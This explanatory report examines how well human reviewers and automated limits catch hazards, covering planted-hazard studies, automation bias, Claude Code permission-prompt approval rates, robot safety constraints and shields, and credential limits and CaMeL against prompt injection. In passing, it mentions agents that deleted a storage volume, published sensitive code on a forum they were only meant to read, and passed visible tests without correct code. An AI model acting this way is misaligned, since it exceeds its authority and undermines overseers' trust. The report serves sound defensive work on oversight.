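These intervals treat every planted hazard as a separate trial, so they understate the uncertainty if a few reviewers account for most of the misses. Judging individual reviewers is even harder, because each radiologist in the hospital study saw only about eight of the planted cases. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results until the sample is large enough, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find. Miss rates vary too much between jobs for an assessor to apply one job's rate to another.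 *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

Someone who relies on reviewers' approvals needs to know how likely an approved action is to be dangerous, and the false approval rate doesn't measure this. Suppose that 5% of actions are dangerous, and that reviewers approve 40% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the safe ones. For 10,000 actions, this gives the following counts.

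| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 200 | 9,025 | 9,225 |
| **Rejected** | 300 | 475 | 775 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The chance that an approved action is dangerous is therefore 200/9,225, or about 2.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022.

Without review the rate would be 5%, so the reviewers more than halve the risk even though they miss 40% of the hazards. Whether 2.2% is acceptable depends on how much harm the 200 dangerous actions could do.

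The weakest number in this calculation is usually the 5%, because nobody knows how many real actions are dangerous. Planting can help here too, provided that the assessor plants safe cases as well. If reviewers approve a share *s* of the safe cases, a share *f* of the dangerous ones and a share *A* of everything, the share of dangerous actions is

(*s* − *A*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example, this is (0.95 − 0.9225) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 5%. But the result is very sensitive to *s*. If the assessor measured *s* as 94% instead of 95%, the estimate would fall to 3.2%. The estimate also assumes that reviewers miss real hazards as often as planted ones.

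### Why people miss rare hazards

Reviewers miss more hazards when hazards are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, in the experiment that established this, people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the cases and 30% when they appeared in 1% of cases.

Evans and colleagues found a similar difference among specialists. In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half of the cases were cancers, and missed 12% on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them, so all 15 could be detected from the images.

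The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The laboratory readers also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on the answer. They did better, though one might expect this knowledge to make them less careful.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. The average shift in how much evidence they demanded was large, though probably overestimated, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

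A small model shows how much the reviewer's threshold can matter. Suppose the reviewer's impressions of danger are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for safe cases and 2 for dangerous ones. A reviewer who rejects everything above 1 misses 16% of the hazards and wrongly rejects 16% of the safe cases. If hazards are rare, those false alarms become tiresome. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts them to about 2% of safe cases, but the reviewer then misses half of the hazards, even though their ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones hasn't changed.

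An assessor who tests reviewers on a batch in which half of the cases are dangerous will therefore probably underestimate how many hazards they miss at work. Planting can also change the rate it measures. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar ones, and added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, this raised detection of the other rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, so a rate measured during a planting program may not hold after the program ends. Planting may not be the best way to improve detection in breast screening, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that it was no more sensitive than having two people read each case.

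### Approving 97% of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a high rate suggests that many users approve commands by reflex.

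The 97% alone doesn't establish this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user should approve nearly all of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. These two invented users have the same approval rate.

| | Dangerous commands rejected | Safe commands rejected | Approval rate | Dangerous commands approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads every prompt** | 90 | 210 | 97% | 10 |
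| **Rejects 3% at random** | 3 | 297 | 97% | 97 |

The rise from 93% to 97% also doesn't show that users became less careful, because the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that they do read plans, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A user may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

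Anthropic obtained better evidence by planting hazards in a coding study, for which it hired 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers rejected it, a false approval rate of 86.4% (95% interval about 84% to 88%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

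If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and users behaved like these testers, about 0.09% of the commands they approved would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% before review. Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers were in the study's environment, where a bad command could not destroy anything of theirs. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and the planted commands were meant to be obvious.

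The decline over a session may be due to fatigue or habit. It could also partly be because sessions with more than 50 prompts involved different people or tasks. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

### Automation bias, uneventful watching and time pressure

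The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. People who rarely do the task also lose the skills they need to judge it.

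*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the term to aviation research and describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and real systems may make different or less frequent errors.

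Controlled trials with language models have found smaller average effects. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7.

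The average understates the effect of the bad advice, because half of the advice in the first group was sound. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. However, no group worked without AI, so the difference combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice, and doesn't show whether physicians would have done better on their own.

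Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, yellow or red signal based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. A warning on the right case evidently helps, but if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT-5.1, the physician sees a reassuring signal beside bad advice.

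CASRA (2018), a Swiss research organization, describes a study of TIP records in which airport screeners with a high workload began to detect fewer threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate first dropped by 2%, then declined faster the longer the shift continued. The European Union limits screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over such a period. Someone who approves an AI agent's commands all day may have no such limit.

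The evidence on time pressure is more limited. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect of rarity did not differ significantly between experiments with and without time limits, but they suspect that researchers who set strict limits also tend to use easier tasks. The comparison also covers only the extra misses caused by rarity, so people in a hurry could still miss more hazards overall. An assessor can test this directly by planting similar hazards in busy and quiet periods and comparing the misses.

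### Hazards that nobody thought to plant

Testers can plant only hazards they can think of. They often have the same training and assumptions as the reviewers, so a hazard that has never occurred to the reviewers may not occur to them either. Suppose reviewers miss 15% of hazards of the kinds testers plant and 90% of hazards of other kinds, and half of real hazards are of those other kinds. Reviewers then miss 52.5% of real hazards, and running more tests with the planted kinds would never reveal this.

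Practice with planted hazards may not help reviewers find other kinds. When Becker and colleagues had students look for two rare letters but planted only one of them, the students got better only at finding that one. Eye tracking in a later experiment suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen more often. A reviewer who keeps seeing planted memory errors might similarly learn to look for memory errors.

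A different method uses the overlap between two reviewers and needs no planted hazards. Suppose two people independently check the same code. One finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If the second reviewer finds half of *all* hazards, the 30 on their list are half of the total, which is therefore

40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

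Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, which leaves an estimated 10 that both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Chance alone gives the estimated total of 60 hazards a rough 95% interval of 50 to 71.

The calculation assumes that hazards the first reviewer misses are no harder for the second reviewer to find than the others. Hidden hazards violate this assumption. Suppose the code contains another 40 hazards that neither reviewer can detect from the information they have. Both lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 60 hazards with 10 missed, but there are actually 100, and the reviewers have missed 50.

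The estimate is also too low if some hazards are merely harder to find than others. Suppose there are 100 easy hazards, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 90 hazards, including 65 that the other also finds, which gives an estimate of about 125 instead of 200.

Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, provide a way to check for this. They showed people the same images twice without saying so, and asked them to find a letter. If people miss a share *P*₁ of the letters the first time and *P*₂ the second time, purely random misses should coincide in *P*₁ × *P*₂ of cases. On a plain background, they did. On a noisy background that imitated a mammogram, people tended to miss the same faint letters again. If *P*₁₂ is the share that they missed both times, the share that they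 would miss every time is

(*P*₁₂ − *P*₁*P*₂) / (1 − *P*₁ − *P*₂ + *P*₁₂).

Li and colleagues tested one person twice, but an assessor can apply the same idea to two reviewers by giving them the same planted hazards. If each reviewer misses 20% of the hazards and their misses are unrelated, both should miss the same 4%. If they both miss the same 10% instead, the formula implies that about 9% of the planted hazards are ones neither can find, and the assessor should not trust an estimate that treats their misses as unrelated.

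Reviewers also miss the same things in practice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the first reader had also missed 32 (71%) of the 45 cancers that the second reader missed. For unrelated misses to overlap this much, the first reader would have to miss about 71% of all cancers, far more than the 20% to 30% that Evans and colleagues cite for screening in general. However, the second reader could see what the first had marked, which may have increased the overlap.

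Choosing reviewers with different skills reduces the number of hazards they both miss, but it can make the estimate too high. If a security specialist finds 40 hazards, a hardware specialist finds 30, and only five are on both lists, the formula gives a total of 240, mostly because the two were looking for different things. The pair may still find more hazards than two similar reviewers would.

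## Setting limits on actions that do not depend on appearance

Even two reviewers with different skills can miss the same hazard. A limit on what a system may do can prevent harm even if nobody notices the danger at the time. If an agent's access token cannot delete data, a reviewer who carelessly approves a deletion does no damage. But someone has to know enough to set the limit beforehand, and the sensors or software that apply it have to work.

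### Limits and trade-offs

In the example of the box and the full cup, the overseer thinks spot A is worth 10 points, but its true value is 0. The overseer thinks spot B is worth 7, which is also its true value. One way to make a robot both useful and understandable is to add the two values for each spot, after multiplying the overseer's estimate by a weight *w*. A then scores 10*w* and B scores 7 + 7*w*, so once *w* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.33, the robot chooses A despite the risk of an electric shock.

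A designer could pick a smaller weight, but the safe range depends on the situation. If a spill lost 80 points instead of 100, A would be worth 2, and the robot would choose A at any weight above 1.67. With a weight of 2, the robot therefore avoids the 100-point spill but accepts the 80-point one, although B is clearly better in both cases.

Suppose the robot may consider only spots whose true value is at least 90% of the best available. The best is 7, so the cutoff is 6.3, and A is excluded. The overseer's preferences matter only among the remaining spots, so the robot cannot choose A however much weight it gives those preferences.

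Safe Explicable Planning, which Hanni and colleagues presented at a conference in 2024, applies this idea to whole sequences of actions. It looks for a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and solves

maximize *V*ₕ(*π*), subject to *V*ᵣ(*π*) ≥ *δ* × (the highest possible *V*ᵣ).

*V*ₕ(*π*) is the average total reward of policy *π* under the human's beliefs, and *V*ᵣ(*π*) is the same average under the robot's own model. The designer sets *δ*, which is above 0 and at most 1. The condition must hold from every situation, so the robot cannot make up for acting recklessly late in a task by acting efficiently early on.

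The search begins with the policy that is best in the robot's model. It changes one action at a time and abandons any line of changes that falls below the limit. Hanni and colleagues prove that this finds every policy that meets the limit and is not outperformed in the human's model by another permitted policy. In a grid with 16 positions and a *δ* of 0.90, the search took 90 minutes on a laptop, while a greedy version that returns only one such policy took about a second.

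The designer can often estimate *δ* from the worst behavior that is still acceptable. In one of the two cliff simulations, the direct route is worth 94 points, the longest detour 90, and a fall much less. Setting *δ* to 90/94, about 0.957, therefore permits the detours and excludes the falls.

In these simulations the human overestimates the danger, so they do not test hidden hazards. The same is true of a third, in which a robot collects coins near a monster and the human wrongly thinks the robot's moves are unreliable. In all three, the limit caps the effort the robot wastes on satisfying an overcautious human.

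An experiment with a physical robot comes closer to the problem. The robot had to bring a napkin to a person at a table. The person expected it beside the plate, but did not realize that a vase of water restricted the robot's arm, which might tip the vase over. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, farther from the person. With *δ* at 0.85, it instead drove to the person's side and put the napkin by the plate. With *δ* at 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. These last two plans gave the person what they expected and avoided the risk they had overlooked, but took more effort. However, the researchers had included the vase and its effect on the arm in the robot's model, so the experiment shows only what a robot can do about a hazard already in its model.

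### Separate limits for the task and for safety

Safe Explicable Planning treats any low-value behavior as unsafe, so it cannot distinguish a slow robot from a dangerous one. Safe Explicable Policy Search, a 2025 method from the same group, maximizes a score for meeting the user's expectations but requires the robot's average task reward to stay above one limit and its average safety cost to stay below another.

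Hanni and colleagues give two reasons for not combining everything into one weighted score. First, the components have different scales, so the weights are hard to choose, and small changes to the weight on safety can change the behavior a lot. Second, a robot could neglect its task and make up the lost score by pleasing the user. An engineer can discuss what a limit such as "no more than this much expected cost" means.

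The method learns through small updates. Each update raises the expectation score as much as possible while an approximate calculation predicts that both limits will hold. If the robot has already broken a limit, the next update is chosen only to reduce the violation, regardless of the expectation score.

In a simulation called PointGoal, the user believed some boxes were fragile and did not know that certain areas of the floor were hazardous. Meeting the user's expectations takes the robot through those areas, so the simulation tests a hidden hazard. The researchers compared four ways of training the robot and averaged the results over three runs.

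| What training maximized | Avoided the boxes | Avoided the hazardous areas |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | No, it pushed one aside | No |
| User's expectations only | Yes | No |
| Weighted sum of task reward and expectations | Yes | No |
| User's expectations, within limits on task reward and safety cost | Yes | Yes |

The first three methods received no information about the hazardous areas, so the result is less impressive than it looks in the table. The experiment shows that a robot with a safety limit beats robots with no safety objective, but not that the limit beats a well-chosen penalty for entering those areas. It also used only three runs.

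A second simulation tested the limit on task reward by itself. The user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way to a goal. The robot pressed both without the limit, but only the closer one with it, because going to the other would have reduced its task reward too much.

The researchers also had a robot arm pass cups to a user who wanted them close by, with a glass in the way (an empty plastic bottle stood in for the glass). When the arm followed only the user's expectations, it knocked the glass over. With both limits, it gently pushed the glass aside and placed the cup near the user. A variant without the task limit lifted the glass out of the way first, which took extra movements. This variant may be safer. The arm's model recorded only whether each object was steady or had slipped, so it could not represent a full glass that stays upright but splashes.

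### How such limits can fail

**The best available value is negative.** If every option has a negative value and the best is worth −10, then 90% of the best is −9, and even the best option fails. The zero point also matters when values are positive. Suppose the designer adds 100 points for completing any delivery. A is now worth 100 and B 107, so the cutoff is 96.3 and A passes, though the spill is as likely and as harmful as before. Setting the cutoff a fixed number of points below the best, such as 1 point, avoids both problems.

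**A rare disaster barely changes the average.** Suppose A has no risk of a spill but a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a fire, which the designer scores as −3,000. That risk lowers A's average score by only 0.3 points, to 9.7, so A still easily beats B. Yet if robots made 1,000 such deliveries a day in total, they would start a fire every ten days on average. An assessor can ask for a separate limit on the probability of a fire that applies however convenient the action is.

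**The limit holds only on average.** If the safety cost must average at most 2.5, nine runs can have a cost of 0 and a tenth can have a cost of 25. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method guarantees safety only in expectation, and that a robot may break stricter limits in individual runs, during training or afterward.

**The model behind the limit can be wrong.** In both papers, the researchers assumed they knew what the user expected instead of measuring it. This matters more for explicability than for safety. If they were wrong, the robot would behave in puzzling ways, but the limit would still apply because it uses the robot's model of the world. A mistake in that model is more serious. If the robot's model also shows the cup as empty, the robot values A at 10, and the 90% rule sets the cutoff at 9. This rules out B, the safe spot, and forces the robot to use A.

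### Shields and barriers for robots

A limit on averages guides the choice of a policy, but a program can also check each action just before the robot carries it out. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe such a program, called a *shield*, which either gives the robot a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the robot has chosen it. Engineers write safety rules, such as "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three ...", in a formal language and supply a rough model of how the surroundings can change. From these, a computer works out in advance which actions could lead to a situation where the robot can no longer avoid breaking a rule.

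The shield has to plan ahead because enforcing a rule such as "do not drive off the cliff" only at the edge would be too late. A car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop, so the shield has to intervene at least that far from the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues want the shield to interfere as little as possible. It requires no information about how the learning system works, but it does require the right rules and a model that includes everything the surroundings might do. For example, a shield against spills can't be derived from a model that leaves out liquids.

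For continuous motion, engineers often use a *control barrier function*, a number *h* that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter changes the robot's command as little as it can while ensuring that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*,

where *α* sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. If a tool must stay 5 centimeters from a switch, *h* is the distance minus 5 centimeters. With *α* at 2 per second, the tool may approach at up to 20 centimeters per second when it is 15 centimeters away, at 2 centimeters per second when it is 6 centimeters away, and not at all at 5.

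Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested such a filter on a humanoid robot that an operator controlled through a virtual-reality headset. Two electrical switches, which carried no current, hung side by side. In each of 12 attempts, the operator tried to work one switch and then deliberately moved the tool toward the other, which it never touched. The operator succeeded with the intended switch in 10 attempts and attributed the two failures to the robot's reach.

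Several details show what this protection relies on:

- The filter kept the *commanded* distance at 50 millimeters or more, but the arm lagged behind its commands and came as close as 49.04. The margin has to cover such errors.
- In one attempt the filter could not find a safe command and froze the arm for 61 seconds, until the operator requested a return to the starting position.
- In a simulation with an outdated map, the robot still pressed its button after the panel had moved 30 millimeters. After the panel had turned by 5 degrees, the robot missed the button but did not hit anything it should have avoided. A larger error in the map might have ended differently.
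- People marked the switches in the camera image, and the operator chose which one the robot was allowed to touch. An operator who chose the wrong switch would have removed its protection.

The filter would therefore not catch the operator's mistakes about which switch is safe. It protects against clumsy movements toward a switch that the operator has correctly ruled out.

Results from moving robots show similar gaps between calculation and reality. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a delivery robot avoided pedestrians but briefly crossed its barrier because of measurement noise and model errors. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a camera-only filter reduced collisions but slowed the robot so much in crowded areas that it sometimes ran out of time.

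*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) presents a shield for robots whose sensors make mistakes. Engineers test the sensor on labeled examples, then calculate a range for each of its error rates. The shield permits only actions that are probably safe under every error rate in those ranges.

Their worked example fits the cup. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40% to 60% chance that the cup is empty. Its camera then reports "empty", which it does for 70% to 90% of empty cups and for 20% to 40% of full ones. In the worst case, the probability that the cup really is empty is

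(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%.

In the best case it is 87%. If the shield requires 60%, it blocks spot A despite the reassuring report.

Such caution can stop a system from acting at all. Scarbro and Mangal simulated an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway, with 200 runs for each setting. They counted a run as a failure if the aircraft left its safe range, and as stuck if the shield blocked every action. These are the settings with the fewest failures for each shield.

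| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the latest camera report | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Uses past reports and a single estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Uses past reports and the full range of error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

The first shield has the lowest failure rate only because it never lets the aircraft finish. Getting stuck may be harmless for an aircraft on an empty taxiway but dangerous for a car on a freeway, so an assessor should ask what the system does when no permitted action remains. According to *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), even a robot with perfect perception can run out of permitted actions.

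The mathematical guarantee also weakens over time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 95%, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and for 100 steps it is below 1%. The simulated aircraft did better than guaranteed, avoiding failure in 66% of runs at the 95% setting. The guarantee also depends on the sensor making mistakes at about the same rates as in the tests, and a dirty lens could change those rates.

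A different kind of failure occurs when every sensor works but nobody wrote the relevant rule. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) points out that a robot carrying a cup of water over a laptop can satisfy all its collision limits and still ruin the laptop if the water spills. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose the missing rules. The model receives the names of the held object and the objects nearby, and answers, for example, that water should not pass above a laptop. The software then uses a barrier function to keep the water out of the space above the laptop, while still allowing a dry sponge to pass.

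This way, engineers don't have to list every hazard, but the method now depends on the language model to recognize hazards and on the software to identify the objects in the camera image correctly. If the software labels the cup of water as an empty cup, nothing prompts the language model to propose the rule. The rule can also be too strict, since it applies even when a shelf between the cup and the laptop would catch the water.

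### Minimum distances for cars

The best-known distance rules for automated cars are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

*d* = *vt* + *at*²/2 + (*v* + *at*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*).

The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the rear car accelerates at *a* during its reaction time *t* and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at its maximum rate *c*. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

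Suppose both cars travel at 20 meters per second (about 45 mph), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, and braking rates of 5 for the following car and 8 for the one in front. The minimum distance is 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 25, or about 29 meters. If worn tires reduce the following car's braking rate from 5 to 4, the minimum rises to about 40 meters. If the car's software still uses 5, the car could follow at 35 meters and pass its own check even though it is too close, and a passenger would see nothing unusual.

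Engineers and regulators therefore have to agree on the assumptions in advance. Very cautious assumptions would leave gaps so large that other drivers would keep cutting in. RSS also requires care where the car's view is blocked, but that depends on an assumption about who might come out and how fast. In Santa Monica, where an SUV hid a child from the car, a safe speed would have depended on whether the software assumed that a hidden child might walk or run.

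Keeping a minimum distance also doesn't make a maneuver sensible. In the highway example from Hanni and colleagues, a car with such a limit could still accelerate and brake hard to squeeze into a small gap because the passenger expects it to. Their second limit, on the car's own task reward, would favor gentler driving and a larger gap. Neither limit would be enough for the school buses. A Waymo car can pass a bus without coming too close to anyone, so a distance rule would not have stopped it. It needed a separate rule about stop arms, and a sensor or remote assistant that recognized them.

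### Limits for language agents

People can restrict what an agent that works on a computer has the power to do. The most robust restriction is a narrow credential, meaning a password or access token that permits only the actions a task needs. Managing web domains never requires deleting a storage volume, so a credential limited to that task would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS even if nobody had predicted what the agent would do.

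A list of permitted actions requires less foresight than a list of forbidden ones, because if a harmless action is left off the permitted list, it fails and the user notices. A dangerous action left off the forbidden list goes through. A permitted list does not help when the task requires the dangerous action, such as changing the production database.

Other limits reduce the harm from mistakes. A service can hold deleted files for 30 days before erasing them, and an email program can delay outgoing messages. Many command-line tools offer a *dry run*, which lists what a command would change without changing anything. A reviewer can then check this list instead of relying on the agent's description. Users accept nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts, so it is safer to have software check the list too and block the command if, for example, it would delete more than 20 files or touch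 anything outside the test folder.

Finally, a program between the agent and its tools can enforce rules on every request. Summer Yue's instruction to wait disappeared during compaction, but a program that blocks email deletion until the user presses a button works even if the instruction is no longer in the model's context.

| Limit | What someone must know in advance | What happens if it is wrong |
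|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | Which actions the task needs | Too broad, and the agent can do damage nobody foresaw; too narrow, and the task fails |
| Reversible actions | Which effects can be undone, and for how long | The harm becomes permanent before anyone notices, or the backup disappears with the original |
| Dry run | How large a change is acceptable | The real command does more than the list showed, for example because files changed in between |
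| Rule-enforcing software | Which requests to block or send to a person | A harmful request that fits the rules goes through |

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich tested CaMeL, a system that uses software to enforce rules on an agent's actions. It protects agents from *prompt injection*, in which a web page or an email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks the rules before every action. The agent completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with this protection and 84% without it. The drop is modest, but someone still has to write and update the rules.

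Protection against attackers also does not stop agents from committing violations under everyday pressures. Separate permissions for reading and posting would have stopped the agent that published sensitive code on a forum it was only supposed to read. But if the user had allowed it to post questions, a simple rule could not have distinguished a harmless line of code from a secret one.

Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code evaluates each command instead of applying a fixed list, so it can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But it missed 11% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted. To prevent irreversible damage, it is safer to give the AI credentials that don't permit it than to rely on a check like this.

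An assessor can test a credential by using it to attempt a forbidden action on a copy of the system, which should block it. The assessor can also check how often people widen an agent's permissions after it gets stuck, because a credential that was narrow at the first review may have become broad since.

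## Checking results independently of how they are presented

Limiting an agent's credentials can stop it from deleting a database, but it can't show that the agent's code is correct. For that, an assessor needs an *independent check*, a test whose result does not depend on how the system presents its work or on the judgment of the overseer who approved it. No check is completely independent, because every check involves some human decision. The table begins with the checks that rely least on a reviewer's impression.

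| Check | What people still have to judge | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Whether the formal statement says what they meant | The requirement can be stated exactly, and a failure would be very costly |
| Withheld and property-based tests | Whether the tests cover the hazard | The output is a program that testers can run many times |
| Simulation with varied hazards | Whether the simulation resembles the real world | A real failure could hurt someone |
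| Critiques, debate and checkable solutions | Which argument is right | No program can decide whether the result is correct |
| Reading internal activity | What the readings mean | The model's output and written reasoning may leave out something important |

### Machine-checked proof

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* checks every proof. In his slides *Lean*, the language's creator, Leonardo de Moura, defines a number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* such that *n* = 2*k* + 1. A proof that 3 is odd has to supply *k* = 1. If it supplies 2, the kernel rejects it, because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. How well the proof is written does not affect the result. Lean has several independent kernels in case one contains an error. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a certificate in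 cryptography, which is quick to check even if it was hard to produce.

In 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results with Lean proofs. An AI model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped write the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*. The release lists twelve main formal statements and the axioms used to prove each. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that someone checking the translation into Lean can read those twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

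The kernel guarantees that each statement follows from its axioms, so a persuasive but faulty step on page 140 can't mislead anyone. But it does not guarantee that the twelve statements express the ten results as mathematicians understand them. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* calls this the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee. A reader commenting on the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) makes the same point about software, where a proof doesn't answer the question "did I write down the right thing?"

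The image program that divided a number of pixels by a width shows how a correct proof can miss a hazard. This Lean theorem, written for illustration, states that the rows never need more pixels than the image has:

```lean
theorem rows_fit (pixels width : Nat) :
    (pixels / width) * width ≤ pixels :=
  Nat.div_mul_le_self pixels width
```

The theorem holds for every width, including zero, because Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. The original program was in C, where the same division can crash. Someone who read "proved for all widths" would reasonably conclude that a damaged file with a width of zero was harmless.

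To find such gaps, someone who did not write the formal statement can translate it back into ordinary language and check what it implies for awkward cases, such as a width of zero. Listing the definitions the statement depends on also helps. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "blueprint" of this kind for the prime number theorem. The blueprint maps every formal statement and its connections to the others.

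Proof is best suited to small, critical parts of a system, such as the rule that decides who may delete data. Large proofs can be expensive. Another comment under the Navier–Stokes post puts the computing cost of OpenAI's Lean formalization at $1 million to $2 million. Proof also can't establish most of what overseers care about, such as whether a cup is full, because these are facts about the world.

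### Withheld tests and properties

Writing a test suite takes less work than writing a proof, but a system may learn to satisfy the tests it can see, as Wen and colleagues' programming model did with its two simple tests. Testers can therefore withhold some tests. They can also write a *property*, a rule that the output must satisfy for every input, and have a computer check it on many random inputs. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced this *property-based testing* in 2000 with a tool named QuickCheck.

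Suppose a delivery robot must stay out of a corridor whenever someone has booked it. An agent writes this invented function to combine overlapping bookings:

```python
def combine(bookings):
    closed = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if closed and start <= closed[-1][1]:
            closed[-1][1] = end
        else:
            closed.append([start, end])
    return closed
```

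The agent can see two tests. Bookings from 9 to 12 and from 11 to 14 should become one closure from 9 to 14, and bookings from 9 to 10 and from 13 to 14 should stay separate. The function passes both, and the code is short and tidy.

The withheld property is that the corridor must be closed throughout every booking. Random testing soon produces a long booking with a short one inside it, such as 9 to 17 and 10 to 11. The function returns a single closure from 9 to 11, because the fifth line replaces the later end time with the earlier one. The robot could therefore enter the corridor between 11 and 17, while people are in it. Keeping the later of the two end times fixes the error.

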